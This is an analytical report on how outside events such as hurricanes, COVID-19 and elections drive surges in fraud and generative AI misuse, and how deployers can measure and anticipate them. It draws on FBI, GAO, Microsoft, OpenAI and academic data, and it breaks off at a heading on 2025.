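# Event-driven surges in generative AI misuse and how deployers can anticipate them

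## What a misuse surge is and which events could set one off

Some people use generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, to defraud, mislead or harass others. A misuse surge is a temporary rise in this misuse around an outside event such as a hurricane, an election or a terrorist attack. The suspicion that events bring waves of such behavior predates generative AI. Days before Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf Coast in 2005, fraudsters began registering Katrina-related websites, hoping to collect donations, according to the FBI's *Beware Hurricane Katrina Relief Scams* (2005), though a bureau expert acknowledged that many of the new sites might be legitimate.

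A fraudster with the same plan today could ask a chatbot to write the appeal, the website copy and the follow-up emails. Before the storm makes landfall, a deployer (a company that offers an AI model to users, whether or not it trained the model) has to guess whether misuse will rise, choose which uses its staff should watch more closely, and decide whether its filters should block more readily in a week when most people typing "hurricane" want help with an insurance claim or a real fundraiser. Some of the rules it will want in place by then take months to write and test.

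The evidence for these decisions is mostly indirect. No AI company appears to have published a daily count of misuse attempts on its models, so the evidence for surges comes from spam filters, fraud complaints, press reports, and the cases that AI companies choose to publish.

### Measuring a surge

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A deployer handles 1,000,000 requests on an ordinary day, and 1,000 of them are attempts at misuse. Its base rate, the share of all requests that are misuse, is therefore 0.1%. Its baseline, the level of misuse it would expect on a given date if the event had not happened, is 1,000 attempts a day. When the storm arrives, daily requests rise to 1,200,000 and misuse attempts rise to 1,800. The surge is the 800 attempts above the baseline.

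Misuse per request has grown less than the raw count, because the storm brought in more users of every kind. It rose from 1.0 to 1.5 per thousand requests, so the rate ratio (the misuse rate during the event divided by the baseline rate) is 1.5, while the ratio of raw counts is 1.8. The rate ratio comes from epidemiology, and the textbook chapter *Measures of Risk* lists it among the standard ways of comparing disease in two groups. *Lesson 6*, a training text on outbreaks from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warns that more cases in resort areas and college towns may only mean more people, and the same caution applies to misuse counts.

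The same text takes the expected number from the previous few weeks or months, or from the same season in earlier years. The seasonal comparison is harder for an AI deployer, because its users and models may have changed a great deal from a year earlier. Having no baseline is worse. *The Effect of COVID-19 Restrictions on Routine Activities and Online Crime* (Johnson and Nikolovska, 2022) reviewed the early research on pandemic cybercrime and found several studies with no data from before the pandemic, which could describe COVID scams but could not show that online crime had increased.

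Staff don't observe the 1,800 attempts directly, either. They see what a classifier flags. A classifier is a program that scores how likely a request or output is to break the rules, and the deployer acts on scores above a threshold, say 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that at this threshold the classifier catches 80% of misuse and also flags 0.5% of legitimate requests, which are false positives. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are misuse.

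| | Ordinary day | Storm day | Storm day, with more confusable legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Misuse attempts | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Misuse flagged | 800 | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| False positives | 4,995 | 5,991 | 9,586 |
| Precision | 14% | 19% | 13% |

The last column assumes that the storm raises the share of legitimate requests wrongly flagged from 0.5% to 0.8%, because a genuine appeal for flood victims closely resembles a fake one. Total flags then nearly double, but a flagged request is slightly less likely to be misuse than on a quiet day, even though misuse has surged. Even in the best of the three cases, about four in five flagged requests are legitimate.

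### Added misuse, re-themed misuse and reporting effects

When a chart shows a sharp rise in storm scams, some of the rise may be added misuse, meaning attempts that would not have happened without the event. Most people mean this kind of misuse when they speak of a surge, and deployers need more reviewers and more computing for checks to handle it.

The rise may also consist of re-themed misuse, which is misuse that would have happened anyway but now takes the event as its subject. For example, someone who sent fake parcel notices last week might send fake offers of relief grants this week. The deployer's workload stays the same even though the lure (the story a scammer uses to get a victim to respond) has changed. A classifier trained on the parcel notices may miss the grant offers, so the deployer needs to add new examples to its detection but doesn't need more staff.

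The best-documented case of re-theming comes from Microsoft, which studied the first months of COVID-19 using data from devices, email and user accounts. COVID-themed attacks rose eleven-fold in the week after the World Health Organization named the disease on February 11, 2020. They still made up less than 2% of the attacks Microsoft saw each month, and total malware detections worldwide barely changed. Microsoft concluded that known attackers had put new lures on existing malware, and that the themed attacks came "at the cost of other attacks." Google's *Protecting businesses against cyber threats during COVID-19 and beyond* likewise described many of the threats as existing malware campaigns updated to exploit attention to COVID-19.

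The finding is more believable because both firms sell security products and would have had little commercial reason to play the wave down. It also shows a flaw in any count of themed attacks. A theme that did not exist in January starts near zero, so its count will seem to rise sharply whatever happens to the total number of attacks. Microsoft's numbers don't measure harm. The same number of attacks can claim more victims if frightened people click more often, and Microsoft thought the universal impact of the crisis had made the criminals' work easier.

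The remaining possibility is a reporting effect, in which recorded cases rise because more people look for them or report them. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) describes a nearly pure example. On October 22, 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects fraud complaints, replaced its online complaint form with a simpler one. Completed online complaints jumped by 28% in the following month. The number of people arriving at the site did not change and telephone complaints showed no similar jump, so the extra complaints came from people who would previously have given up halfway. These complaints were disproportionately about telemarketing and impostor scams, so an analyst who didn't know about the new form could easily have mistaken the change for a surge in impostor scams.

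FTC testimony to Congress put US fraud reports at 3 million in 2025, up from 2.6 million in 2024. That rise of about 15% is only slightly more than half the 28% increase that a better web form once produced in one of the channels feeding the total. Much of the national increase is probably still real, because reported losses grew faster than reports did, from over $12 billion to $15.9 billion, and the agency traces the long upward trend largely to people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. But complaint counts are sensitive to small changes in how many victims report. Only 5% of fraud victims say they complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that takes complaints about companies, according to a survey that Grosz and Raval cite. If that share rose to 6%, complaints would increase by a fifth with no additional fraud.

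An AI company can also mistake better detection for a surge in misuse. If a storm warning prompts its safety team to build a hurricane-scam classifier and assign two investigators to it, they will find hurricane scams whether or not misuse has risen. The CDC lists similar causes of spurious disease outbreaks, including a changed case definition, heightened awareness, and better diagnostics. A reporting effect doesn't require extra capacity or new training examples, although someone still has to read the reports. To check for one, the team can keep the old classifier running unchanged alongside the new one and count misuse across all themes together. If only the new classifier shows a rise, the classifier itself is the most likely cause.

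### Opportunity and motive

Routine activity theory, which the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979, could explain why events matter. It holds that a crime needs a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet with no capable guardian present. Everyday habits determine how often that happens, so crime can rise or fall while the number of people willing to commit it stays the same.

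The theory began with street crime, and Johnson and Nikolovska explain how it applies to the internet. Offender and victim may meet indirectly, as when a victim opens an email the offender sent hours before. Moderators, spam filters and antivirus software act as guardians, of varying quality. A hurricane changes the targets most and leaves the fraudster's desire for money unchanged. For a week or two, millions of people are looking for somewhere to donate or waiting for word about aid, so a message from an unknown relief fund no longer seems odd. The hurricane also weakens the guardians a little, since filters have few examples of the new lures.

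Johnson and Nikolovska tested the idea on monthly UK crime reports from January 2014 to August 2021. Britain imposed and lifted lockdowns three times, so they could check whether crime rose when each lockdown began and fell back when it eased. They included doorstep fraud, such as bogus tradesmen, as a contrast, because a lockdown should deprive it of targets. After allowing for long-term trends, seasons and the timing of the restrictions, they found that online shopping fraud and hacking rose in months when people moved about less, while doorstep fraud rose when people moved about more.

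The most persuasive evidence is that doorstep fraud moved in the opposite direction. If victims had simply become more willing to report crime during the pandemic, both kinds of fraud should have risen. Online crime also dropped once restrictions eased, which would be hard to explain if burglars had retrained as online fraudsters. Hacking fits the pattern less well, because it did not follow the later peak in shopping fraud and its link with online sales was not statistically significant. One possible explanation is that official takedowns of phishing sites acted as a guardian and held hacking back, but the paper did not test this.

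A national lockdown changes everyone's daily routine for months. Most trigger events (outside events suspected of raising misuse) are far less disruptive, so the British result supports the mechanism better than it supports any particular forecast for a storm or an election. The result is still useful to deployers, who can probably learn more by considering what people will do differently next week and which messages they will expect than by guessing how many new criminals the event will create.

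Generative AI complicates this because it changes how much a given number of offenders can do. If a scam crew can run only so many campaigns, it has to drop an old theme to take up a new one, as Microsoft saw in 2020. Generating text and images with AI loosens that limit. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) studied the views of 43 specialists in keeping abuse off online platforms. They concluded that the technology greatly increases the scale and speed of attacks and lowers the barrier to entry. These findings rest on expert judgement, not counts of attacks. If they are right, an event may now add more misuse than it did in 2020, when new themes almost entirely replaced old ones.

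### How much warning events give

Elections and tax deadlines are scheduled, so a deployer can prepare for them months ahead. Hurricanes and epidemics already under way are forecastable days or weeks ahead, but it is uncertain where they will hit hardest. Attacks and earthquakes are sudden, so the deployer will have to improvise whatever it has not already prepared.

The date of an event is a poor guide to the size of the surge. Many commentators predicted a "deepfake deluge" of AI-made fakes of real people and events for the 2024 elections, but *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of AI in the politics of Taiwan and India, notes that this kind of deceptive use was more limited than researchers had expected. The study also found a wider range of uses than journalists and fact-checkers had been looking for, so defenders misjudged much of the content even though they anticipated the timing.

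Even when an event can be forecast, the timing of the misuse is hard to predict, because misuse seems to follow public attention more than physical danger. In Microsoft's data, coronavirus-themed attacks in South Korea were minimal at the start of February 2020, although the virus had already arrived. They rose sharply in the middle of the month, as local outbreaks and travel restrictions filled the news. This evidence calls for some caution, because Microsoft matched headlines to a curve of attacks, and in March 2020 there was a headline near every peak. A later Korean peak around May 23, when civic life was reopening, was unexplained at the time of writing. Still, a deployer that starts monitoring at the first case or the first storm bulletin may well be watching too early and in the wrong country.

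### Who reacts to an event

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) collected 191 press reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024 and sorted them by goal, including swaying opinion, making money, scams, harassment and reaching a larger audience. Most cases needed hardly any technical skill. Press reports over-represent whatever journalists notice, and the collection is now old, so its categories are more useful than its proportions. Four groups of actors account for most event-driven misuse.

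Fraudsters want money, and an event is one of many lures they can use to get it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network running "pig butchering" scams, in which the scammer builds a relationship with the victim before draining their savings. The network approached American men in their forties in medical jobs by replying to their posts about golf. Such groups have good reason to switch lures when a storm offers a better story, but they can use a topic like golf at any time.

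State operators run influence operations, coordinated attempts to sway opinion that hide who is behind them. Routine activity theory fits these operators least well because an event can change their motive, as when they want to affect an election. Much of their work, though, appears to be routine. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably belonging to a Chinese contractor for provincial governments, that took real local reporting on electricity auctions and asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips blaming data centres for household bills. Most of the posts drew little or no response. OpenAI also banned a separate cluster of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons against US tariffs and technology policy. A set of X accounts with apparent ties to this tariff campaign spread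 false stories about stolen ChatGPT data at around the time of a new US tariff announcement, and OpenAI found the timing notable. As far as OpenAI could tell, none of these X accounts posted text from its models, so a count of ChatGPT misuse would have missed them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that such actors combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models, so the absence of a rise in one deployer's logs is weak evidence that no surge is happening.

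People seeking attention or advertising income need an audience, and a disaster or war quickly creates one. Marchal and colleagues' examples include AI-generated images that circulated as scenes from the Israel–Hamas conflict. Events seem most likely to cause additional misuse in this group, since a striking fake takes minutes to make and nobody would bother making it without the event.

Ordinary users will send most of the event-related requests on any given day, and some of what they make is misleading without being malicious. Marchal and colleagues found examples of political outreach, self-promotion and advocacy that break no terms of service but still blur the line between authentic and fake. For example, a volunteer might ask for a heart-rending picture of a flooded street to put on a genuine appeal. A classifier has little information to distinguish that request from a fraudster's.

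## What fraud and spam did after disasters and during COVID-19

Sixteen days after Hurricane Katrina made landfall in 2005, the FBI knew of more than 4,000 Katrina-related websites, over four times as many as a week earlier. Louis Reigel, then its top cybercrime official, said his staff could not close fraudulent sites as fast as new ones appeared, and that the bureau was seeing more scams than after the Indian Ocean tsunami the previous December. Some sites imitated charities, especially the American Red Cross, to collect card and Social Security numbers. Some emails that promised photographs of the damage carried a virus.

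The fourfold growth, however, covered everything on the subject, so it would have included legitimate efforts, such as a church collecting blankets, as well as fraud. Complaints come closer to measuring harm, and Reigel had received "hundreds" of them. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 231,493 complaints in 2005, or about 630 a day. At that pace some 10,000 would have arrived in the sixteen days after landfall, so even 900 complaints about Katrina would have been less than a tenth of the total. But many victims had not yet seen a bank statement that early, and someone who gives $50 to a fake charity may never learn that it was fake.

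### Complaints and surveys after disasters

Twenty years later, the official numbers are not much better. *Disaster Assistance Scams*, a May 2026 review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded that nobody knows how common these scams are, but that victims underreport them. The best federal source is the National Center for Disaster Fraud, a Justice Department office. Unlike most fraud complaints, the ones it receives are tied to particular disasters. GAO counted the complaints that the center referred to other agencies in 2023 and 2024, which it assumed had enough detail to act on. It found 2,167 about identity theft, 120 about home repairs and contractors, 90 about insurance, 68 about people posing as government officials, and 63 about charities.

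Identity theft draws 34 times as many complaints as fake charity appeals, which rank last even though they are probably what most people picture when they hear "disaster scam". Typically, a thief uses a survivor's name and Social Security number to claim federal aid, and the survivor finds out when the government rejects the real application. Cheated donors usually don't notice the fraud, so the ranking reflects how easily people discover each type as well as how often it happens. Staff at the center also have no precise definitions for the categories. They can file one complaint under several headings, and a disaster scam may end up under "cybercrime" or "other fraud".

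Surveys can reach people who never file a complaint. Using a Census Bureau survey from the summer of 2024, GAO reports that disasters had displaced between 3 million and 3.9 million American adults in the previous year, and that between 61.5% and 77.3% of them encountered a possible scam offer within a month. The survey, which the bureau labels experimental, invited more than a million households and had a weighted response rate of 6.5%. In a June 2025 Harris Poll commissioned by an accountants' association, 37% of adults said they had experienced scams or fraud after a disaster. The poll asked about respondents' entire lives and counted price gouging as fraud. Its respondents were not a random sample, and GAO warns against using it to compare one type of scam with another.

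None of these figures gives a rate ratio, because there is no comparison group. People also receive dubious offers in ordinary months. If 50% of unaffected adults would report one, a figure of 70% among displaced adults implies a rate ratio of 1.4, but if 70% of unaffected adults would, the disaster made no difference. The complaint counts also lack a baseline, since they don't include the number of people exposed or a count for the same places in a quiet year.

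Most other federal databases do not record whether a scam was related to a disaster, and the agencies have no common definition of a scam. GAO recommended in April 2025 that the FBI lead an effort to write one. The FBI agreed in principle but pointed to the different laws that agencies work under, and the FTC said it had used "scam" and "fraud" interchangeably for decades. Even where a relevant category exists, it may be new. In its tables on victims over 60, the FBI marks charity fraud as a type it did not capture in 2023 or 2024, so the tables can't be used to compare charity fraud before and after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which both struck in 2024.

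### Fraud that arrives months later

The GAO review shows that disaster fraud can continue long after the news coverage ends. A state emergency office told GAO that flood repairs are usually quick but that rebuilding after a fire can take two to three years, and a homeowner can meet a dishonest contractor at any point in that time. Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022. Between January and April 2023, one unlicensed contractor in Sarasota County signed more than 38 contracts for carports, sheds and screen rooms, took over $100,000 in deposits, and never began the work. Another man was still finding victims through social media in January 2024.

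Prosecutors won these cases, and GAO chose them as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the fraud comes late. Complaint data are a poor guide to that too. After a disaster, officials receive so many complaints that they have to pick the ones most likely to end in a conviction, and some get no follow-up. A representative of one state attorney general said an investigation can cost more than the victim lost.

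The two kinds of fraud would look very different to a deployer. Requests for fake donation appeals should cluster around the time of the storm and include its name. A crooked contractor might ask a chatbot months later for an estimate, a deposit agreement and website text, in the same words an honest builder would use. Monitoring hurricane-related requests for only two weeks might catch the appeals but would almost certainly miss the contractor.

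### What Microsoft saw during COVID-19

COVID-19 produced much better data than any hurricane because security companies and police forces were already counting incidents when it began. In Microsoft's data, COVID-themed attacks jumped elevenfold after the World Health Organization named the disease and peaked worldwide in the first two weeks of March 2020, as governments closed borders. They then settled at a lower level that was still above early February's. By the end of March, every country had had at least one such attack.

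Within individual countries, the number of COVID-themed attacks tracked national news. In the United States, attacks first peaked at the end of February, when the first death was confirmed, and reached their highest point in mid-March, when the country banned international travel. They then fell to 20,000 to 30,000 a day through April and May. In Britain, attacks declined in late March and rose again from April 6, when Prime Minister Boris Johnson went into intensive care. After he left hospital on April 12, they held at about 3,500 a day until roughly the end of the month. They dropped to around 2,000 a day after the government announced that the country was past the peak of infections.

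Microsoft described COVID-themed attacks as "a changing of lures, not a surge in attacks". In early April, it was finding COVID-related attachments or links in about 60,000 messages a day, a small share of the millions of malicious messages it detected. Its analysts had counted 76 malware variants using the theme. The operators of Trickbot and Emotet, two of the most widespread malware families at the time, were among those who had rewritten their lures.

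Microsoft cited its nearly level total of malware detections as evidence that COVID-themed attacks replaced older ones, but the total could also have stayed nearly level if the new attacks had come on top of the older ones. If a company blocks 1,000,000 attacks in a normal month and an epidemic adds 20,000, the total rises by only 2%, which ordinary monthly variation would hide. The better evidence for replacement is that analysts recognized the attackers and their tools. This does not prove that each COVID message replaced an older one, since a gang can also send more mail from the same servers.

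The total still sets an upper limit on the increase. If themed attacks made up less than 2% of the total, they increased misuse worldwide by at most about 2%, even if every one of them was additional. The share may have been larger in one country during its worst week. But a deployer who planned from the elevenfold figure alone would prepare for a much larger surge than the filters recorded.

### What British victims reported

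Crime reports changed sharply that same spring. In *Empty Streets, Busy Internet*, Kemp, Buil-Gil and colleagues (2021) analyzed monthly counts from Action Fraud, the UK's national reporting center for fraud and cybercrime, for April 2017 to July 2020. They used an ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that forecasts a series from its own past values and past forecasting errors. They fitted it to the months up to March 2020, when the first lockdown began, and used it to forecast a range that should contain 95% of outcomes if nothing unusual was happening.

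Cybercrime, which covers hacking, malware and attacks that knock websites offline, was well above the range from March to May and returned to it in June. Total fraud was outside its range in May and June and returned in July. Fraud by fake online sellers and buyers rose steeply in the spring and was still unusually high when the data ended. Dating fraud jumped after lockdown began, then fell back towards its earlier upward trend.

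Ticket fraud fell almost to zero during COVID-19 because cinemas were shut and airports nearly empty, so few people were looking for tickets. This type of fraud happens largely online, but people spending more time on the internet was not enough to increase it. An event that causes a surge in some scams can also make others unworkable.

The rise also affected individuals almost entirely. Cybercrime and fraud reported by organizations stayed within the forecast range, except for online shopping fraud, which rose sharply in June and July. Kemp and colleagues suggest that closed businesses may have given criminals fewer opportunities, or that disrupted firms may have failed to notice and report attacks. They also consider whether home working moved the risk from company networks to people's own laptops, but think this unlikely because organizations have more to steal.

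Four months of forecasts is a short test, but Johnson and Nikolovska had a longer series, which ran to August 2021. On average, monthly reports of online shopping fraud rose from about 3,900 before the pandemic to 7,900 during it, and reports of hacking rose from about 930 to 1,590. Reports of doorstep fraud, which they used for comparison, fell from about 470 to 400. They warn against reading much into these averages, because online crime was growing anyway.

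Their statistical model deals with that growth by working with changes. Two series that both climb for years will appear to be related even if they have nothing to do with each other, so the model asks whether fraud rose more than usual in the particular months when daily life changed more than usual. In outline:

change in reports = *b* × change in daily activity + *c* × change in lockdown status + calendar effects + carry-over from earlier months + error

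"Daily activity" is either the use of bus and train stations, from Google's phone location data, or the value of online sales. The model includes the lockdown term so that *b* reflects what people did and not just the lockdown rules. With station use as the measure, *b* is negative for both online crimes and positive for doorstep fraud.

In the same table of averages, online sales rose from £1,080 million before the pandemic to £2,295 million during it, a factor of 2.1, while shopping fraud rose by a factor of 2.0. Fraud per pound spent online therefore did not rise, and may have fallen by about 5%. This calculation is crude, and the warning about averages applies to it too, but it suggests that much of the extra fraud came from extra shopping. A deployer whose traffic doubled in the same way would see twice as much misuse and a rate ratio of about 1.

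### Did online crime fall back again?

In Northern Ireland, online fraud and hacking rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, kept rising, and showed no sign of returning to their earlier trend in the first fourteen months. Violence and shoplifting dropped sharply with the stay-at-home orders and recovered afterwards. *Offline crime bounces back to pre-COVID levels, cyber stays high* (Buil-Gil, Zeng and Kemp, 2021) used police records from April 2015 to May 2021 to estimate the immediate change at each of three lockdowns and the trend over the following months.

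Most of the rise also didn't line up with the lockdown dates. The first lockdown, in March 2020, came with an estimated jump of about 3 online consumer frauds a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. The third, with its stay-at-home order in January 2021, came with a statistically significant jump of about 55 a month, when the earlier trend would have predicted a little over 100. Hacking and similar crimes rose significantly in the months after the second lockdown. Johnson and Nikolovska therefore overstate the result when they cite the study as finding no association between lockdown timing and online crime.

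Johnson and Nikolovska object that the Northern Irish model treats each month's crime figures as independent of the last month's, which they are not. But Buil-Gil and colleagues got similar results from a second version that allows for the dependence. Johnson and Nikolovska's stronger criticism is that a lockdown is a crude measure of what people do. Northern Ireland's second lockdown closed schools and pubs without ordering anyone to stay at home, and people moved about nearly as much as before. Also, with only about a hundred cases a month, a real increase of ten would be indistinguishable from random variation.

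The British figures that fell back in the summer of 2020 are more consistent with this than they first appear. Kemp and colleagues' data end in July, between lockdowns, when shopping fraud was still above its forecast. *Hands, face, cyber space*, a later summary for N8 PRP, a policing research partnership of northern English universities, found that online consumer fraud and dating fraud had stayed above the pre-pandemic trend, most likely because people kept some of their new habits. Part of the surge therefore became a new baseline, and a company that had promised to relax its precautions once fraud returned to its 2019 level might have waited for years.

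Hawdon and colleagues surveyed Americans about online victimization and found no difference between their samples from before and during COVID-19. They suggested that the rises in other studies might come from changes in reporting, which would be a serious problem for all findings based on police data. But as Johnson and Nikolovska point out, respondents in the "pandemic" sample were describing the twelve months up to April 2020, most of which came before the pandemic. The fall in ticket fraud also counts against a general increase in reporting, though not decisively, since there may have been less ticket fraud to report.

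### How attacks can stay level while victims increase

Microsoft counted attacks and the British researchers counted victims, so a higher success rate would show up only in the British data. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 malicious messages, a million messages would produce 150 victims instead of 100, while the number of attacks would stay the same. In the same post in which it denied a surge in attacks, Microsoft wrote that successful attacks were increasing in countries hit by the outbreak, as fear and the desire for information grew, but it gave no figure.

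The two sets of data also cover different crimes. Microsoft's products detect malicious files, links and sign-in pages. The most dramatic British increase was in a kind of fraud that uses none of these, in which a seller advertises something such as a games console, takes the money and sends nothing. The advertisement need not mention the virus, because the fraud works when shops are shut. Most of Microsoft's COVID-themed attacks, by contrast, probably did not add to the total amount of misuse. Searching for surges by the event's name will therefore find many attacks that only borrow its theme and miss additional misuse that doesn't mention it.

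The categories overlap in one place, because Action Fraud's cybercrime figures include malware. Those figures were above forecast for three months, while Microsoft's worldwide malware detections barely changed. Either a higher success rate for attacks or a rise in hacked email and social media accounts could explain the difference, but the published data aren't enough to tell. Action Fraud also counts hacked accounts as cybercrime, and malware detections would mostly miss them.

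Like Microsoft, an AI company almost never sees who lost money. It sees requests, which are attempts at fraud or preparations for them. If its logs show no increase in these requests during a disaster, its workload has not grown, but each request that gets through may be doing more harm.

### Fraud and the economy

Recessions are slower events, and many people expect them to bring fraud. *The Cyclicality of Fraud* is the largest test of that idea. In it, Raval and Rosenbaum, both economists at the FTC, compared complaints with local employment across the United States. They used ten datasets, including complaints to the FTC and the FBI and the internal records of a large money transfer company. They measured elasticities, the percentage change in complaints associated with a 1% change in employment.

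Fraud complaints as a whole hardly follow the business cycle, and their elasticity with respect to employment is close to zero. A 10% rise in employment goes with anything from 5% fewer complaints to 2% more, depending on the version of the model, and in three of the four versions the effect is not distinguishable from zero.

Complaints about some kinds of fraud closely follow local employment, but in opposite directions. Complaints about investment scams rise with employment, when people have money to invest, with an elasticity of 2.76. Complaints about identity theft and debt collection rise when employment falls, with elasticities of −1.84 and −5.55. On these estimates, a 5% fall in local employment would go with about 13% fewer complaints about investments, 10% more about identity theft, and a third more about debt collectors. Losses over $10,000 become more common in good times, and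 losses under $100 become more common in bad times.

Raval and Rosenbaum attribute the identity theft result to governments paying out more in unemployment benefits and stimulus checks during a downturn, which makes a stolen identity worth more. Identity theft complaints spiked nationally during the pandemic, when governments made these payments on a huge scale. Identity theft is also the largest category in GAO's count of disaster complaints, where the payments are federal aid. The evidence suggests that identity theft is the kind of misuse that most deserves extra attention after almost any large emergency, and the day payments open for applications is more important to watch than the day of the storm.

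The study's design limits what it can show about sudden events. To isolate local differences, its model controls for anything that affects the whole country in a given year, which removes most of the effect of a national shock such as COVID-19. The data are annual, which is too coarse to show what happened in the week after a plant closed. Raval and Rosenbaum also have to assume that people are equally willing to complain in good times and bad. If the unemployed have more time to fill in forms, or need the refund more, some of the apparent increase in hard times comes from a greater tendency to report.

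The study also checked employment in the places where the money went, to see whether unemployment drives people into fraud. In one set of money transfer complaints, fraud rose where jobs were disappearing. The other set showed no clear relationship, and complaints about businesses in general rose where employment was growing, possibly because growing firms also cut corners. This evidence gives deployers little reason to expect a wave of new scammers in every downturn.

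### How much of it involves AI

Until recently, nobody in the US government counted AI-related fraud complaints. The FBI introduced a label for them in its 2025 figures and applied it to 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints that IC3 received that year, or about 2%. Those cases accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or about 4%. The shares differ a good deal by type of crime, as these FBI figures show.

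| Type of crime | All complaints, 2025 | AI-related | Share | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million |
| Charity | 662 | 19 | 2.9% | $0.5 million |
| Employment | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million |
| Romance and false confidence | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million |
| Posing as government | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million |
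| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million |

Investment scams account for seven in ten of the dollars lost. These scams often run for months and can start at any time of year. Charity fraud, the category closest to a classic disaster scam, gets many warnings but produced only 19 AI-related complaints in a year that began with the Los Angeles wildfires. A few more may be among the AI-related complaints with no listed crime type, since the listed types add up to only about 13,500.

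The AI-related count is certainly an undercount to some degree, because the label depends on what victims noticed. A donor can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a well-written appeal. The FBI takes the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses as a sign that many victims don't realize AI was involved. That may well be right, but the gap would be the same if most of those scammers hadn't used AI. The label could also include too many cases, since it covers complaints "reporting AI-related information", which seems broad enough to include a victim's mistaken guess or a fraud that sold shares in a fictitious AI company.

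The count's main limitation for studying surges is that it is annual and there is no earlier count to compare it with. It can't show whether AI-related complaints rose in January 2025, when the fires were burning, in hurricane season, or at all. Monthly counts by type of crime would do much to answer this, and the FBI could presumably produce them, since each complaint arrives on a known date.

Most of the claims about AI and disasters come from people who sell protection. PropertyCasualty360 (2025), an insurance trade publication, reported over 100,000 deepfake-related attacks in the United States in the previous year and interviewed Brian Long, the chief executive of the security company Adaptive Security, about why such scams follow hurricanes and fires. The figure covers attacks of every kind, so it doesn't show how many followed hurricanes. In KSBY's *Deepfake scams on the rise*, a local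 television report, Long says that scammers concentrate on hurricane season and on people close to the damage. The report describes fake videos of celebrities such as Dolly Parton and the football player Patrick Mahomes helping after a disaster, which lead viewers to bogus donation pages. Other accounts post similar AI-made images merely to gain followers and advertising revenue. The examples are believable, and Long may be right about the timing, but his company benefits from alarm and he gives no counts that would let anyone check his claim.

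GAO found one case with firmer sourcing, which came from investigators in a state attorney general's office. They said overseas scammers had set up websites that copied the state's emergency page and added a donation link. Some of the sites displayed an AI-generated picture of the US Vice President. The office got the sites removed and does not know of anyone who gave money. Apart from the picture, the scheme is the same as one the FBI described in 2005, in which scammers copied the Red Cross website.

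## What influence operations and AI-made political content did around elections

If elections reliably raise misuse, the resulting surges are the easiest to prepare for, because deployers know many election dates years in advance. We can now check whether they do against three years of elections, ending with the US midterms of November 3, 2026.

### Fears and findings in 2024

Experts expected the 2024 US presidential election to be the "first AI election", with a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). More than 2 billion people in at least 50 countries voted that year.

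By May 2024, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had identified AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023 (17%), TechInformed reported. A forecast of AI interference at every national election would therefore usually have been wrong. The true share is probably higher, because British researchers will miss more interference in languages they don't read.

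At the end of the year the institute concluded that AI-generated content had amplified conspiracy theories and other harmful narratives, according to Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections*. But Carter's *Researchers Urge for Safeguards Against Future AI Election Threats* quotes Sam Stockwell, one of the institute's researchers, on "a lack of evidence that AI has changed the course of an election result".

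That is reassuring about voters, but deployers can learn little from it about their workload, because an operation that persuades nobody still sends requests. In a classified review, US intelligence agencies found no evidence that a foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 election, but they did find that Russia, Iran and China had each run influence campaigns, according to anonymous sources cited in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026). The agencies had reached similar conclusions about 2020 and 2022. This record is a good reason to expect foreign campaigns at the next US election, but a weaker reason to expect a rise in them, because Congress requires these reviews after elections and they offer no comparison with non-election years.

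### The 250,000 refused pictures

The closest thing to a published count of election misuse at an AI company comes from OpenAI (2024), which estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden or Tim Walz in the month before Election Day, or over 8,000 a day. OpenAI gave no figure for any other month, so the estimate doesn't show how much the election raised the count. The increase would be about a quarter if ChatGPT refused 200,000 such requests in an ordinary month, but fivefold if it refused 50,000.

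Monthly figures for the same five names would be of limited help. Vance and Walz joined their parties' tickets in July and August 2024, and that spring hardly anyone outside their home states wanted a picture of either. Their counts would have climbed steeply from almost nothing, as Microsoft's counts of COVID-themed attacks did. Refused requests for pictures of any real person, as a share of all image requests, would be a fairer measure.

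A refused request is also not necessarily misuse. ChatGPT refused to make images of real people in general, so the 250,000 refused requests must include harmless ones, such as a picture of Trump for a birthday card, and repeated attempts by the same person. Some of the others were presumably attempts to make a convincing fake, but nobody can tell from the total how many.

OpenAI's figures show how much legitimate demand an election brings. About a million ChatGPT responses that month directed people to CanIVote.org, an official guide to where and how to vote. On Election Day and the day after, about 2 million responses referred people asking for results to news sources such as the Associated Press. OpenAI had seen no influence operation related to the US election go viral or build a lasting audience using its models.

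### Scams and false voting information in 2025

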